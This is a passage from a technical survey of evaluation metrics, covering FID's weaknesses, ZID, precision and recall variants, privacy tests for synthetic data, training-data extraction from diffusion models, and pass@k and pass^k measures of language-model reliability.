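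Both values are high because 512 images are far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. A covariance matrix estimated from 512 images has a rank of at most 511, so it shows no variation in at least 1,537 of the 2,048 directions. Another 512 images will vary in somewhat different directions, and the formula counts the mismatch as distance even when both sets are real. *MIND* (2026) gives this as the reason evaluators usually use 10,000 or 50,000 images. In Chen's figures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the FID between two real sets fell from 24.3 with 2,000 images in each to 1.99 with 25,000.

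The small sets also gave the noise an advantage. Chen had fitted the noise to one reference set, including that sample's random quirks, which the held-out photographs couldn't match. With unlimited images, the photographs would score 0 and the noise could at best tie with them.

A tie is still a serious failure, and Chen gives a short proof that such ties are always possible. For any feature distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance, some other distribution has the same mean and covariance, so any metric that depends only on those two quantities gives a distance of zero between them. The other distribution can be the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance if the original isn't Gaussian, or one built from random plus and minus signs if it is. Coin is the one-dimensional case of the sign construction, and it gets a perfect score against N(0,1) even though it can produce only two outputs.

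*The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) notes that this blind spot is the same whichever network supplies the features, and illustrates it with a uniform distribution between −√3 and √3, which also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. KID has a similar blind spot, since it is zero whenever two distributions match in their means, covariances and third-order moments. In Chen's experiment, the KID estimates for the noise and for the held-out photographs were both close to zero.

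Trained generators can have a milder form of the problem seen with Chen's noise. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained generators to minimise FID directly and reached 0.72. Real ImageNet photographs from outside the training set score 1.68, so by FID the generated images were better than real ones. When the researchers averaged the distance over six feature networks, on a scale where those real photographs score 1, the generators with an FID of 0.72 scored between 4.9 and 10.2. In a separate comparison, people preferred real photographs even to images from the best generator tested, which had an FID of 0.77.

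Selection alone can lower the score too. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated 250,000 faces, tuned a weight for each to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 using those weights. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 with no clear improvement in the pictures. They also found that, with nobody trying to manipulate the score, Projected FastGAN had about the same FID on faces as the generator StyleGAN2, although its faces were visibly more distorted. Projected FastGAN had relied on an ImageNet classifier during training.

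### What ZID adds

Chen's proposed alternative, ZID, outputs a score for how far the generated set is from the real one, a p-value, and an indication of whether the generated set is too varied or not varied enough.

The score combines six statistics, two from each of three measures of similarity between images. In each pair, the first statistic reflects whether images resemble their own set more than the other set, and the second whether one set is more tightly clustered. To get the p-value, Chen pools the two sets, shuffles the labels "real" and "generated", and recalculates the score, typically 499 times. If the real and generated images came from the same distribution, the original score would be unlikely to stand out from the shuffled ones.

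The noise images had a ZID score of 17.2, higher than all 499 shuffled scores. The held-out photographs scored 0.86 with a p-value of 0.328, which is no evidence of a difference. (Chen cautions that the p-value for the noise isn't a proper test, because the images had been fitted to the reference set.)

FID can't show whether a generated set is too varied or too narrow, because swapping it with the reference set leaves the score unchanged. Chen compared FID with ZID on DiT-XL/2, an image generator, by varying its *guidance*, a setting that makes images more typical of the requested category but less varied. FID was lowest at a guidance of 2 and rose on either side. ZID's reading was "too varied" at 1 and "not varied enough" at 2, 4 and 8, so a developer would know whether to raise or lower the guidance.

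ZID scores are comparable only when they are computed with the same features, reference images and number of images. ZID is also a population-level metric, so a high score doesn't show which images are bad.

### How much of a score is luck

Two sets of images from the same model get slightly different FIDs, and so do two models trained in the same way. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured both effects in *The FID Lottery*. They trained one image generator, SiT-B/2, 25 times, each time with a different random seed, which determined the starting weights, the order of the training images and the noise added during training. They then generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each network, which gave 250 FID scores.

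The FID scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The ten scores from a single network had a standard deviation of about 0.14. The averages of the 25 networks had a standard deviation of 0.44, so retraining changed FID 3.2 times as much as resampling did. Generating more images from one network doesn't reduce the variation between networks.

The researchers repeated the measurement on four sizes of the model and at many points during training. The spread between networks stayed at roughly 1 to 2% of the average FID and was no smaller for larger models. For the largest model, the luckiest network needed one million training steps to reach the score that the unluckiest reached after two million.

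Dufour and colleagues recommend three changes to how researchers report FID:

- tune the guidance separately for each network and sampling seed;
- report an error bar over several training runs;
- treat any gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive.

Tuning the guidance cut the spread between networks from 1.26% to 0.67%, but it also changed which networks ranked best, and eight of the 25 moved at least five places.

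The 1.3% threshold looks too lenient for comparing two single training runs. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.3%, the standard deviation of the difference between two scores is 1.3% × √2, or about 1.8%. Two equally good methods would then differ by more than 1.3% about half the time. Elsewhere, the researchers advise against reporting a gain below 3 to 4% as real without further training runs, which is more consistent with this calculation. They measured only one family of models on one dataset, so the percentages may not apply to other generators.

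The spread between training runs matters to a researcher claiming that a new training method is better than an old one. A buyer choosing between two finished networks won't retrain either, so only the smaller spread between sets of images matters, which was about 0.4% of the score in this experiment.

### What FID is still good for

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues criticize FID but consider it dependable for several uses. A very high value is a fairly reliable sign that training has failed, and the trend during a training run shows whether the model is still improving. When developers adjust settings within one kind of model, a lower FID generally means better pictures. They base this partly on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models. They trust FID least for comparing models with different architectures or training methods, which is how published papers often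 use it.

Defenders of FID also point out that it needs no human raters and is quick to compute. Jayasumana and colleagues timed the distance calculation for 30,000 images at about seven seconds. Generating the images takes longer, and in their tests a reliable FID needed over 20,000 of them, whereas CMMD gave consistent values with far fewer.

Another reason to keep FID is that researchers have reported it for almost a decade, so a new model's score can be compared with hundreds of old ones. Dufour and colleagues give this as one reason it still dominates. The comparison is fair only if everyone used the same reference images, sample size and software. Dufour and colleagues cite work by Parmar and colleagues in which the method of resizing or compressing images shifted FID by as much as the improvements that researchers report.

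The best argument for FID is that it can detect lost diversity. Anyone judging Constant's outputs one at a time would pass them all, because 0 is a typical value, but Constant's FID is 1, a hundred times Model B's. However, FID combines fidelity and diversity in one number, while precision and recall measure them separately.

Chen's own tests partly support this argument. With only 200 images per set, FID detected the removal of two of CIFAR-10's ten categories in 93% of trials, compared with 85% for ZID. When Chen kept every category but moved all the images' features 5% closer to their average, FID detected the change in only 8% of trials, hardly more than the 5% expected from false alarms, while ZID detected it in 97%.

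Larger losses of variety are easier to detect. Chen generated sets of 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of StyleGAN2, while tightening a setting that restricts the model to more typical faces. FID rose from 6.0 to 57.9, even though individual faces became more realistic by the usual measure.

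## Scoring individual synthetic samples

Unlike FID, *precision* and *recall* measure fidelity and diversity separately. Precision is the share of generated samples that look real, and recall is the share of real samples that the generator covers. Both are averages of yes-or-no judgments on single samples, so a developer can find the samples that lowered the score.

### Drawing a boundary around real data

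Judging one sample requires a boundary between realistic and unrealistic features. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' 2019 method builds this boundary by placing a ball around each real sample that reaches to its third-nearest real neighbour. Together, the balls approximate the *support* of the real data, the region where real samples occur. A generated sample passes if it falls inside any ball, and precision is the share that pass. Recall is the share of real samples that fall inside balls built the same way around the generated samples.

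A single outlier in the real data can make this boundary too loose. Suppose the real data are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20, and each ball reaches to the nearest neighbour. The first four balls have a radius of 1, but the ball around 20 has a radius of 17 and stretches from 3 to 37. Generated values of 12 and 30 both pass, although the nearest real value is 8 away from 12 and 10 away from 30.

*Density* and *coverage*, which Naeem and colleagues proposed in 2020, reduce this problem. Density counts how many balls each generated sample falls in, so a sample that lies only in an outlier's ball scores lower than one in a crowded area. Coverage is the share of real samples whose ball contains at least one generated sample.

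### α-precision and β-recall

The support also doesn't reflect how often each kind of sample occurs. A generator of cat pictures that mostly produces one rare breed can still get perfect precision and recall if it occasionally produces all the other breeds. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel et al., 2022) replaces the support with a series of nested regions.

The *α-support* of a distribution is the smallest region that contains a share α of it. For N(0,1), the 0.9-support runs from −1.645 to 1.645, and the remaining tenth counts as outliers. Writing $S_r^\alpha$ for the α-support of the real data and $S_g^\beta$ for the β-support of the generated data, the two metrics are

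$$P_\alpha = \Pr(X_g \in S_r^\alpha), \qquad R_\beta = \Pr(X_r \in S_g^\beta)$$

The first, α-precision, is the chance that a generated sample $X_g$ falls in the most typical share α of the real data. The second, β-recall, is the chance that a real sample $X_r$ falls in the most typical share β of the generated data. A generator that matches the real data puts exactly 90% of its samples in the real 0.9-support, so a higher figure is as much a fault as a lower one. The *integrated* α-precision sums up the whole curve:

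$$1 - 2\int_0^1 |P_\alpha - \alpha|\,d\alpha$$

It is 1 at best and 0 at worst, and integrated β-recall has the same form.

Ordinary precision is 1 for both Constant and Coin, the two one-dimensional generators from the FID comparison, but their integrated scores differ. Constant always returns 0, which lies in every α-support, so $P_\alpha$ is 1 for every α and the integrated score is 0. Coin returns −1 or +1, which lie in the α-support only when α is at least 0.683, and its integrated score is 0.43.

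A generator can have good α-precision and still miss part of the real distribution. One that drew from N(0,1) and dropped the minus signs would have $P_\alpha = \alpha$ for every α, yet it would never produce the negative half of the real values. Its β-recall would be β/2, which gives an integrated score of 0.5. Both scores are perfect only when the real and synthetic distributions are identical.

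Real data rarely have an α-support that anyone can write down. Alaa and colleagues therefore train a neural network $\Phi$ to squeeze the real samples into a ball with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Training minimises the sum, over all real samples $x_i$, of

$$\ell_i = r^2 + \frac{1}{\nu}\max\{0,\ \|\Phi(x_i)-c\|^2 - r^2\}$$

The first term favours a small ball, and the second penalises real samples that lie outside it. Typical samples end up near the centre, so the α-support becomes simply the ball around $c$ that holds a share α of the real samples. Three classifiers then give the verdicts:

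- The fidelity classifier passes a generated sample that lies inside that ball.
- The diversity classifier takes a real sample and finds the nearest of the β most central generated samples. It passes the real sample if that neighbour is no farther away than the real sample's own $k$th-nearest real neighbour, usually the fifth.
- The authenticity classifier fails a generated sample that looks like a copy of a training record.

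Averaging each classifier's verdicts gives the model's α-precision, β-recall and authenticity.

### The authenticity test on a few points

The authenticity classifier finds the training record nearest to a generated sample. It rejects the sample if no other training record is closer to that record than the sample is.

Suppose there are three training records in the plane: A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (5, 3). A and B are 1 apart, and C is 5 from its nearest neighbour, B.

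| Generated sample | Nearest record | Distance to it | That record's distance to its nearest neighbour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | A | 0.1 | 1 | Copy |
| (0, 1.2) | A | 1.2 | 1 | Authentic |
| (5, 7) | C | 4 | 5 | Copy |
| (5, 9) | C | 6 | 5 | Authentic |

Two of the four samples pass, so the model's authenticity is 0.5. The third sample is much farther from any record than the second, but it fails because C is isolated. This is partly sensible, since a loose resemblance may be enough to identify an unusual patient. The fourth passes because it is far from every record, so far that it may not describe a possible patient.

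The test also fails many samples that are not copies. A sample fails when it and its nearest record are each other's nearest neighbours, which is common among unrelated records. Suppose a hospital ran the test on new real patients, with a large training set and continuous measurements. If each record holds one measurement, the patient's nearest record is across the smaller of the two gaps on either side of the patient. The patient fails if that gap is also smaller than the gap on the record's other side, which has a probability of (1/3)/(1/2), or two thirds. With two measurements the probability is 62%, and it falls towards one half as the number of measurements grows.

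A flawless generator would have an authenticity score between about 0.33 and 0.5. Alaa and colleagues interpret a score of 0.4 to mean that 60% of patients may have had personal information exposed, but data from entirely new patients could produce the same score.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, found the same weakness in images. When they replaced the training images with test images that the generators had not been trained on, the percentage of authentic samples hardly changed. They suggest that this percentage reflects fidelity more than copying.

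### Auditing synthetic patients

Because each sample is scored separately, a publisher can discard those that fail. Alaa and colleagues call this *auditing*, and they tried it on synthetic records of Brazilian COVID-19 patients. They made a synthetic dataset with each of four generators, trained a model on each dataset to predict which patients would die, and tested the models on real patients. The best dataset came from ADS-GAN, a generator designed to avoid identifiable records. Discarding its imprecise and inauthentic records raised the model's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.78.

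The scores for the audited dataset are harder to interpret. Integrated α-precision rose from 0.77 to above 0.99, and authenticity necessarily rose from 0.59 to 1 because the audit discards every record that fails. Integrated β-recall fell from 0.29 to 0.20, which suggests lost variety, but ordinary recall rose from 0.61 to 0.87. The paper's main text says integrated α-precision ranked the four generators correctly, but in its appendix the generator whose data produced the worst predictor has the highest score on that metric.

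Alaa and colleagues also re-examined a 2020 contest, the Hide-and-Seek challenge, in which entrants synthesised intensive-care records from a Dutch hospital database. The organisers judged 16 entries by how well predictive models trained on the synthetic data performed. The winner simply added random noise to real patients' records. The resulting data had competitive precision and recall, but its authenticity was among the lowest. High authenticity alone did not make an entry good either, since two entries with a precision and recall of zero had a perfect authenticity of 1.

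### Variety and rare cases

The diversity classifier labels real samples, so individual generated samples have no diversity score. If a generator like Constant produces only one output, its lack of diversity shows up only in the labels of the real samples that don't resemble that output.

Alaa and colleagues tested this with synthetic handwritten digits. They began with 1,000 of each digit and gradually replaced the digits 1 to 9 with more zeros. Integrated β-recall fell as the other digits disappeared, while integrated α-precision held steady because the zeros were as realistic as before. Ordinary recall didn't change until only zeros remained.

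An audit can cause the same loss. Suppose 5% of real patients have a rare disease and the other 95% fill the 0.95-support. A generator produces 1,000 records, and the publisher discards those outside that region.

| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Common patients | 910 | 910 |
| Realistic patients with the rare disease | 40 | 0 |
| Impossible patients | 50 | 0 |
| Share of records that are realistic | 95% | 100% |
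| Share with the rare disease | 4% | 0% |

The audit removed every impossible patient, but 40 of the 90 discarded records were realistic. A predictor trained on the remaining 910 would learn nothing about a disease that affects one in 20 real patients. Raising α to 1 would keep the rare patients, but it would also keep any impossible record no farther from the centre than the most distant real patient.

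Auditing even a flawless generator's output at α = 0.9 discards a tenth of the samples, even though they are all realistic, and lowers integrated α-precision from 1 to 0.9. The auditor also chooses α by judgment, whereas a conformal method uses labelled past cases to set a threshold with a proven average error rate.

### Fourteen sanity checks

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics on artificial data for which the right answer was known. Two of the three had also worked on α-precision, one of the metrics they tested.

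They turned failures reported in earlier research, along with some new ones, into 14 checks with pass criteria that a program could apply. In one check, the real data follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the synthetic data follow the same distribution with a shifted mean. As the synthetic mean moves from far below the real one to far above it, a metric should rise and then fall. It passes if its average over ten repeats is at least 0.2 higher in the middle than at either end, with the middle close to the highest value and the ends close to the lowest. A second, stricter criterion requires values within 0.05 of 0 at the ends and of 1 in the middle. The metric must meet each criterion in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions.

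Most checks had more than one criterion, so each metric received 30 pass-or-fail results.

| Fidelity metric | Failures out of 30 | Diversity metric | Failures out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour precision | 19 | Nearest-neighbour recall | 21 |
| Density | 12 | Coverage | 17 |
| Integrated α-precision | 19 | Integrated β-recall | 21 |
| Precision cover | 20 | Recall cover | 17 |
| Symmetric precision | 20 | Symmetric recall | 21 |
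| Probabilistic precision | 17 | Probabilistic recall | 20 |

The last three pairs date from 2023, and each was an attempt to repair a known fault in the earlier metrics.

Every metric failed to respond properly when the real and synthetic data differed greatly in one dimension and matched in many others. Most of the metrics rely on Euclidean distance, which changes little in this case. If the means differ by 6 in one dimension and 1,000 other dimensions match, the typical distance between a real and a synthetic sample is about 45.1, compared with 44.7 between two real samples. In a patient record, that one dimension could be blood pressure, with an impossible value.

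Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. In their tests with 64 dimensions, the best integrated α-precision any generator could get was about 0.5, a score that meant bad data in fewer dimensions.

They answer three objections. The first is that artificial data are unrealistic. They reply that simple data isolate one fault at a time, and that a metric that fails on them is unlikely to work on more complex data. The second is that some checks may be irrelevant or flawed. They accept this, but argue that a critic would have to throw out many checks before any metric passed nearly all of the rest. The third is that an imperfect metric can be useful. They agree, but say that users still need to know its faults.

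The reply about flawed checks persuasively defends the overall conclusion, but the counts are a poor guide to how often a metric will mislead someone. The 30 results overlap, and some criteria are very strict. One check requires metrics to distinguish continuous values from rounded ones, and most failures occurred only when the rounding was very fine. All 12 metrics passed the looser criterion for the shifted mean, so they can at least detect a large, simple difference.

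### Training images that reappear

Copying is the clearest case for checking samples one at a time, because a single copied record can expose someone.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues recovered near-identical copies of more than a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen, two diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. The recovered images included company logos and photographs of identifiable people.

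Stable Diffusion takes a written prompt, so the researchers could use the captions of images that appeared many times in its training data. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how they also tested models that take no prompt. They trained 16 models, each on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and generated about 1.05 million images. When they compared these with the training set, they found that the models had reproduced 1,280 different training images, or about 2.6% of the collection. In their tests, diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs, an older kind of generator.

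The comparison used a *calibrated* distance, which divides the distance to the nearest training image by the typical distance to other training images nearby. Without this step, a plain picture of sky could look like a copy because it resembles many other pictures of sky.

Stein and colleagues applied the calibrated distance to 100,000 images from each of 41 generators. Most of the generators trained on CIFAR-10 had copied some training images exactly. For generators trained on three larger datasets, the researchers found no conclusive evidence of exact copying, though a few outputs closely reconstructed training images.

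Stein and colleagues then compared these results with automatic copying scores. One comes from *feature likelihood divergence*, originally called the feature likelihood score. This metric places a Gaussian around each generated image's features and measures how likely held-out real images are under the mixture of these Gaussians. A high share of Gaussians that fit the training images too closely is supposed to indicate copying, but it correlated poorly with the copying they had found. They recommend searching for copies directly with the calibrated distance, although this is laborious and needs tuning.

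### Does distance to the nearest record measure privacy?

Publishers of synthetic tables often use a simpler version of this search. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, describe the three most common tests. Each compares the synthetic records with real "held-out" records that the generator never saw:

- *Identical match share* is the proportion of records that exactly match a training record.
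- *Distance to closest record* (DCR) is the distance from each record to its nearest training record.
- *Nearest neighbour distance ratio* divides that distance by the distance to the second-nearest training record.

The synthetic set passes if it has no more exact matches with the training data than the held-out set has, and if its closest records, usually judged at the 5th percentile of distance, are no closer to the training data than those of the held-out set. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, half of the leading vendors of synthetic data rely on such tests alone to demonstrate privacy.

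In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) checked whether synthetic datasets that passed all three tests were private. They used *membership inference attacks*, which are attempts to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In seven of nine combinations of generator and dataset, every synthetic dataset passed all three tests, yet the attacks often succeeded. For one combination, the researchers attacked all 1,000 training records. The attack reached an AUROC of at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54.

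The most vulnerable record in the study belonged to the only person in a US census dataset whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of the synthetic sets generated with the person in the training data and in none of those generated without them, so anyone who saw it in a synthetic set could infer that the person had been in the training data. The distance tests missed this because the synthetic records with that value differed from the person's record in other ways and weren't the closest ones to it.

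Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), in *ReMIA*, compared a DCR test with stronger attacks. The DCR test detected a risk in 3 of 33 combinations of dataset and generator, while the strongest attack detected one in 19 of the 21 combinations on which they ran it. They work for a vendor of synthetic data and were proposing a rival metric, but their result agrees with that of Yao and colleagues. The main argument for DCR is that it needs little computation. It takes less than a fifth of a second once the data exist, while the strongest attack required training the generator 1,200 times.

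That attack also targeted the most unusual record in each dataset. When the researchers aimed it at a record of median unusualness, it detected a risk in only 9 of 21 combinations. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports the recommendations of 13 privacy experts, who advise against testing only records chosen in advance as vulnerable. Unusual records aren't always most at risk, so a test limited to them can miss other vulnerable records.

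The same panel advises against using similarity to training records as a stand-alone measure of privacy. A close match matters little if the training record couldn't identify anyone. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that even an exact match doesn't prove copying, because two people can share the same values.

A publisher should still search for copies, since a set full of them is unsafe and the search takes little effort. But the person from the Netherlands would still have been at risk even if the publisher had removed every copy.

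*Differential privacy* applies to the training procedure instead of the finished records. It adds randomness so that including or excluding one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^\epsilon$, apart from a small allowance for failure. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ that factor is about 1.1, but at $\epsilon = 10$ it is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee. The expert panel considers $\epsilon$ informative only when it is close to 0.

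Actual leakage can be far below that limit. On the same census dataset, Scassola and colleagues' strongest attack did little better than guessing against a differentially private generator with ε = 10, and reached an AUROC of 0.80 when ε was 1,000. However, every generator in their experiments that showed no significant privacy risk also produced poor synthetic data.

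## Measuring whether a model succeeds every time on the same prompt

A language model's answer to the same prompt can change every time, so an evaluator has to run the prompt repeatedly to estimate the model's probability of success on it. A publisher can check a synthetic record once and release it, because the record won't change afterwards.

Benchmark accuracy is the average of these probabilities, so it hides how much they differ between prompts. Two other averages of the same probabilities show this variation.

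### pass@k and pass^k

*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a prompt succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ succeed. For a prompt with success probability $p$, these are $1-(1-p)^k$ and $p^k$. A benchmark's score is the average over its prompts. pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick the working program out of several attempts. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for tasks such as customer service, where the agent has to get the same request right for every customer.

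Since $p$ is unknown, the evaluator runs the prompt $n$ times, counts $c$ successes and calculates

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad k \le n$$

$\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ attempts, so the second formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. Suppose a model succeeds in five of six attempts. Five of the 15 ways to choose four attempts leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 1/3. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because every choice of four includes a success.

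A simpler estimate of pass^4 is the observed success rate to the fourth power, (5/6)⁴ or 0.48. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that this "plug-in" estimate amounts to drawing the attempts with replacement, so one success can count several times. The estimate is too high on average. If the true success probability is 0.5, pass^4 is 0.0625, but the plug-in estimate from six attempts averages about 0.13.

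The unbiased formula, however, gives zero for any prompt with fewer than $k$ successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tested agents on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each, reports the plug-in estimate for this reason. The zeros average out correctly over many prompts but describe any single prompt poorly.

Both unbiased formulas assume that the attempts are exchangeable. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this assumption holds when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If an agent refunds an order on its first attempt, the refund will already be in place on its second, so the evaluator has to reset the database between attempts.

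### Scatter and Patch at 90%

Suppose Scatter and Patch, the two models from the first section, are now only 90% accurate. Scatter has a 0.9 chance of success on every prompt. Patch always succeeds on 90% of prompts and never on the rest, which are the ones in Welsh.

| | Scatter | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^4 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| pass^20 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| pass@4 | 0.9999 | 0.90 |

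For any model with accuracy $a$, pass^k is at least $a^k$, which is Scatter's value, and at most $a$, which is Patch's. At 90% accuracy, pass^4 can therefore be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.90. At 99% accuracy, the range for pass^4 narrows to between 0.96 and 0.99, but the range widens with more attempts, and pass^100 can be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.99.

Pass@2 and pass^2 always add up to twice the accuracy, so if two models are equally accurate, the one that gains more from a second try is less likely to succeed both times. Scatter and Patch are both 90% accurate, but Scatter has a pass@2 of 0.99 and a pass^2 of 0.81, while Patch has 0.90 for both.

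### Chains of steps

An agent's task may take many steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, a task of $m$ steps succeeds with probability $p^m$. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. To complete 90% of such tasks, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

Completing a chain differs from pass^k because the steps of a chain are usually different prompts. Patch and Scatter each complete a chain of four randomly drawn prompts with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Patch does better only when the steps are alike. If every chain is either all English or all Welsh, Patch completes 90% of them, whatever their length.

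Checking each step and retrying failures helps a great deal if the failures are like Scatter's, but retries still don't help Patch. With a perfect check and one retry, Scatter's success rate per step rises from 0.9 to 0.99, so a ten-step chain succeeds 90% of the time instead of 35%.

Software engineers ask a similar question about a run of separate tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define a model's reliability as its chance of getting through a given number of future tasks with no failures, where the operational profile determines which tasks come up. If a random task fails with probability $f$, that chance for $N$ tasks is

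$$(1-f)^N$$

The evaluator has only an estimate of $f$, and uncertainty about $f$ affects the predicted chance of a run without failures. Suppose the evidence makes failure rates of 0.5% and 1.5% equally likely. The chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure is 61% at the first rate and 22% at the second, for an average of 41%. Using the average failure rate of 1% in the formula instead gives 37%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a method that includes this uncertainty in the prediction and gives a range of answers to reflect different starting assumptions.

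The method covers only tasks that each start in a new session with no shared memory. Steps in an agent's chain aren't independent in this way. An early mistake can spoil everything after it, so $p^m$ is too high. An agent that can repair its mistakes, however, will do better than $p^m$.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that combines repeated attempts with small changes to the prompt. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants, which change details such as names, word order or the layout of an image but keep the same kind of task at the same difficulty. (The correct answer may change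 too.)

Each model answered every prompt six times, without tools. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to prompt $j$ of a family, the family's score is

$$\text{family pass}^4 = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A family's score estimates the chance that 16 attempts, four at each of its four prompts, all succeed. The model's score is the average over the 136 families. The measure is strict because one wrong answer out of 24 lowers a family's score to 1/3, and three wrong answers on any one prompt lower it to zero.

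| Model | Accuracy on a single attempt | pass^4 on one prompt | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

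The five best models, shown in the first five rows, have 96 to 98% accuracy, but their family pass^4 ranges from 80.5 to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, behaves much more like Patch than like Scatter. If it had been equally likely to fail on every prompt, its pass^4 would have been 0.978⁴, or 91.5%. Its actual pass^4 was 97.5%, close to the maximum of 97.8%, so its failures were mostly on prompts that it got wrong every time.

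Most of the drop comes from requiring success on four different prompts. Failing one prompt is only weakly linked to failing its near-copies. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 80.5%, close to the 77.4% it would have been if failures on the four prompts had been independent. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt. Different models often failed on the same prompt. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts had 11 in 324. Such failures are repeatable, but they are harder to filter out than Patch's because nothing as obvious as the language distinguishes the bad prompt.

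Kelly and colleagues conclude that a lack of capability rarely explains the leading models' failures on these tasks. Their evidence is family pass@4, the chance of at least one success in the same 16 attempts, which is 100% for each of the top five. This is a weak test because one success on any of the four prompts is enough, so it doesn't show that the model could ever solve the prompt it got wrong six times out of six. Averaged across the models, prompts that a model failed on every attempt account for roughly half of the shortfall in family pass^4. The other half comes from prompts that a model sometimes gets right, which are the only ones where a second attempt could help.

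About 95% of the 5,823 failed attempts were wrong answers, and nearly all the rest were refusals or answers that hit the length limit. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Longer reasoning did little to reduce these perception errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

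These figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. The researchers kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts, and they filtered the variants in a similar way, so the exam leaves out the many easy prompts that models always get right. Sixteen of the 18 models in the results came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts, which makes the comparison between models fairer. But later models are still more likely to fail a prompt that an earlier model failed than an ordinary prompt.

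The exam also has no human score for consistency. At least three of four people solved each seed prompt, and 90.8% of their individual answers were right, but nobody asked them to answer the variants or repeat the task. People might not get 16 out of 16 very often either.

### The same question in other words

Users phrase the same request in different ways. Two studies from the University of Maryland measured how much the wording matters when the meaning stays the same.

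The first, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026), tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four factual and mathematical benchmarks, with random sampling of words turned off. Its mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differed from the majority result across all wordings.

Accuracy typically moved by no more than five points, but the mismatch rate was often several times larger than the change in accuracy. For the small model Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy didn't change, but the mismatch rate was 23%. This can happen because gains and losses cancel. If a model that answered 80 of 100 questions correctly now gets ten of those wrong and ten of the other 20 right, its accuracy is still 80%, although 20 results have changed.

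The 23% includes more than switches between right and wrong answers. On the two factual benchmarks, the graders had a third label for questions that a model declined to answer, so a change from a wrong answer to no answer counts as a mismatch. For example, Qwen-3 0.6B had a mismatch rate of 9% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, even though its accuracy was 0.0% both before and after paraphrasing.

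The second study, *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026), avoids this problem by counting only success and failure. It defines a question's *accessibility* as the probability that a model succeeds across wordings with the same meaning. A model's *accessibility profile* is the spread of these values over a benchmark. The *reliable share* is the proportion of questions that the model answers correctly in every wording tested, typically seven to ten.

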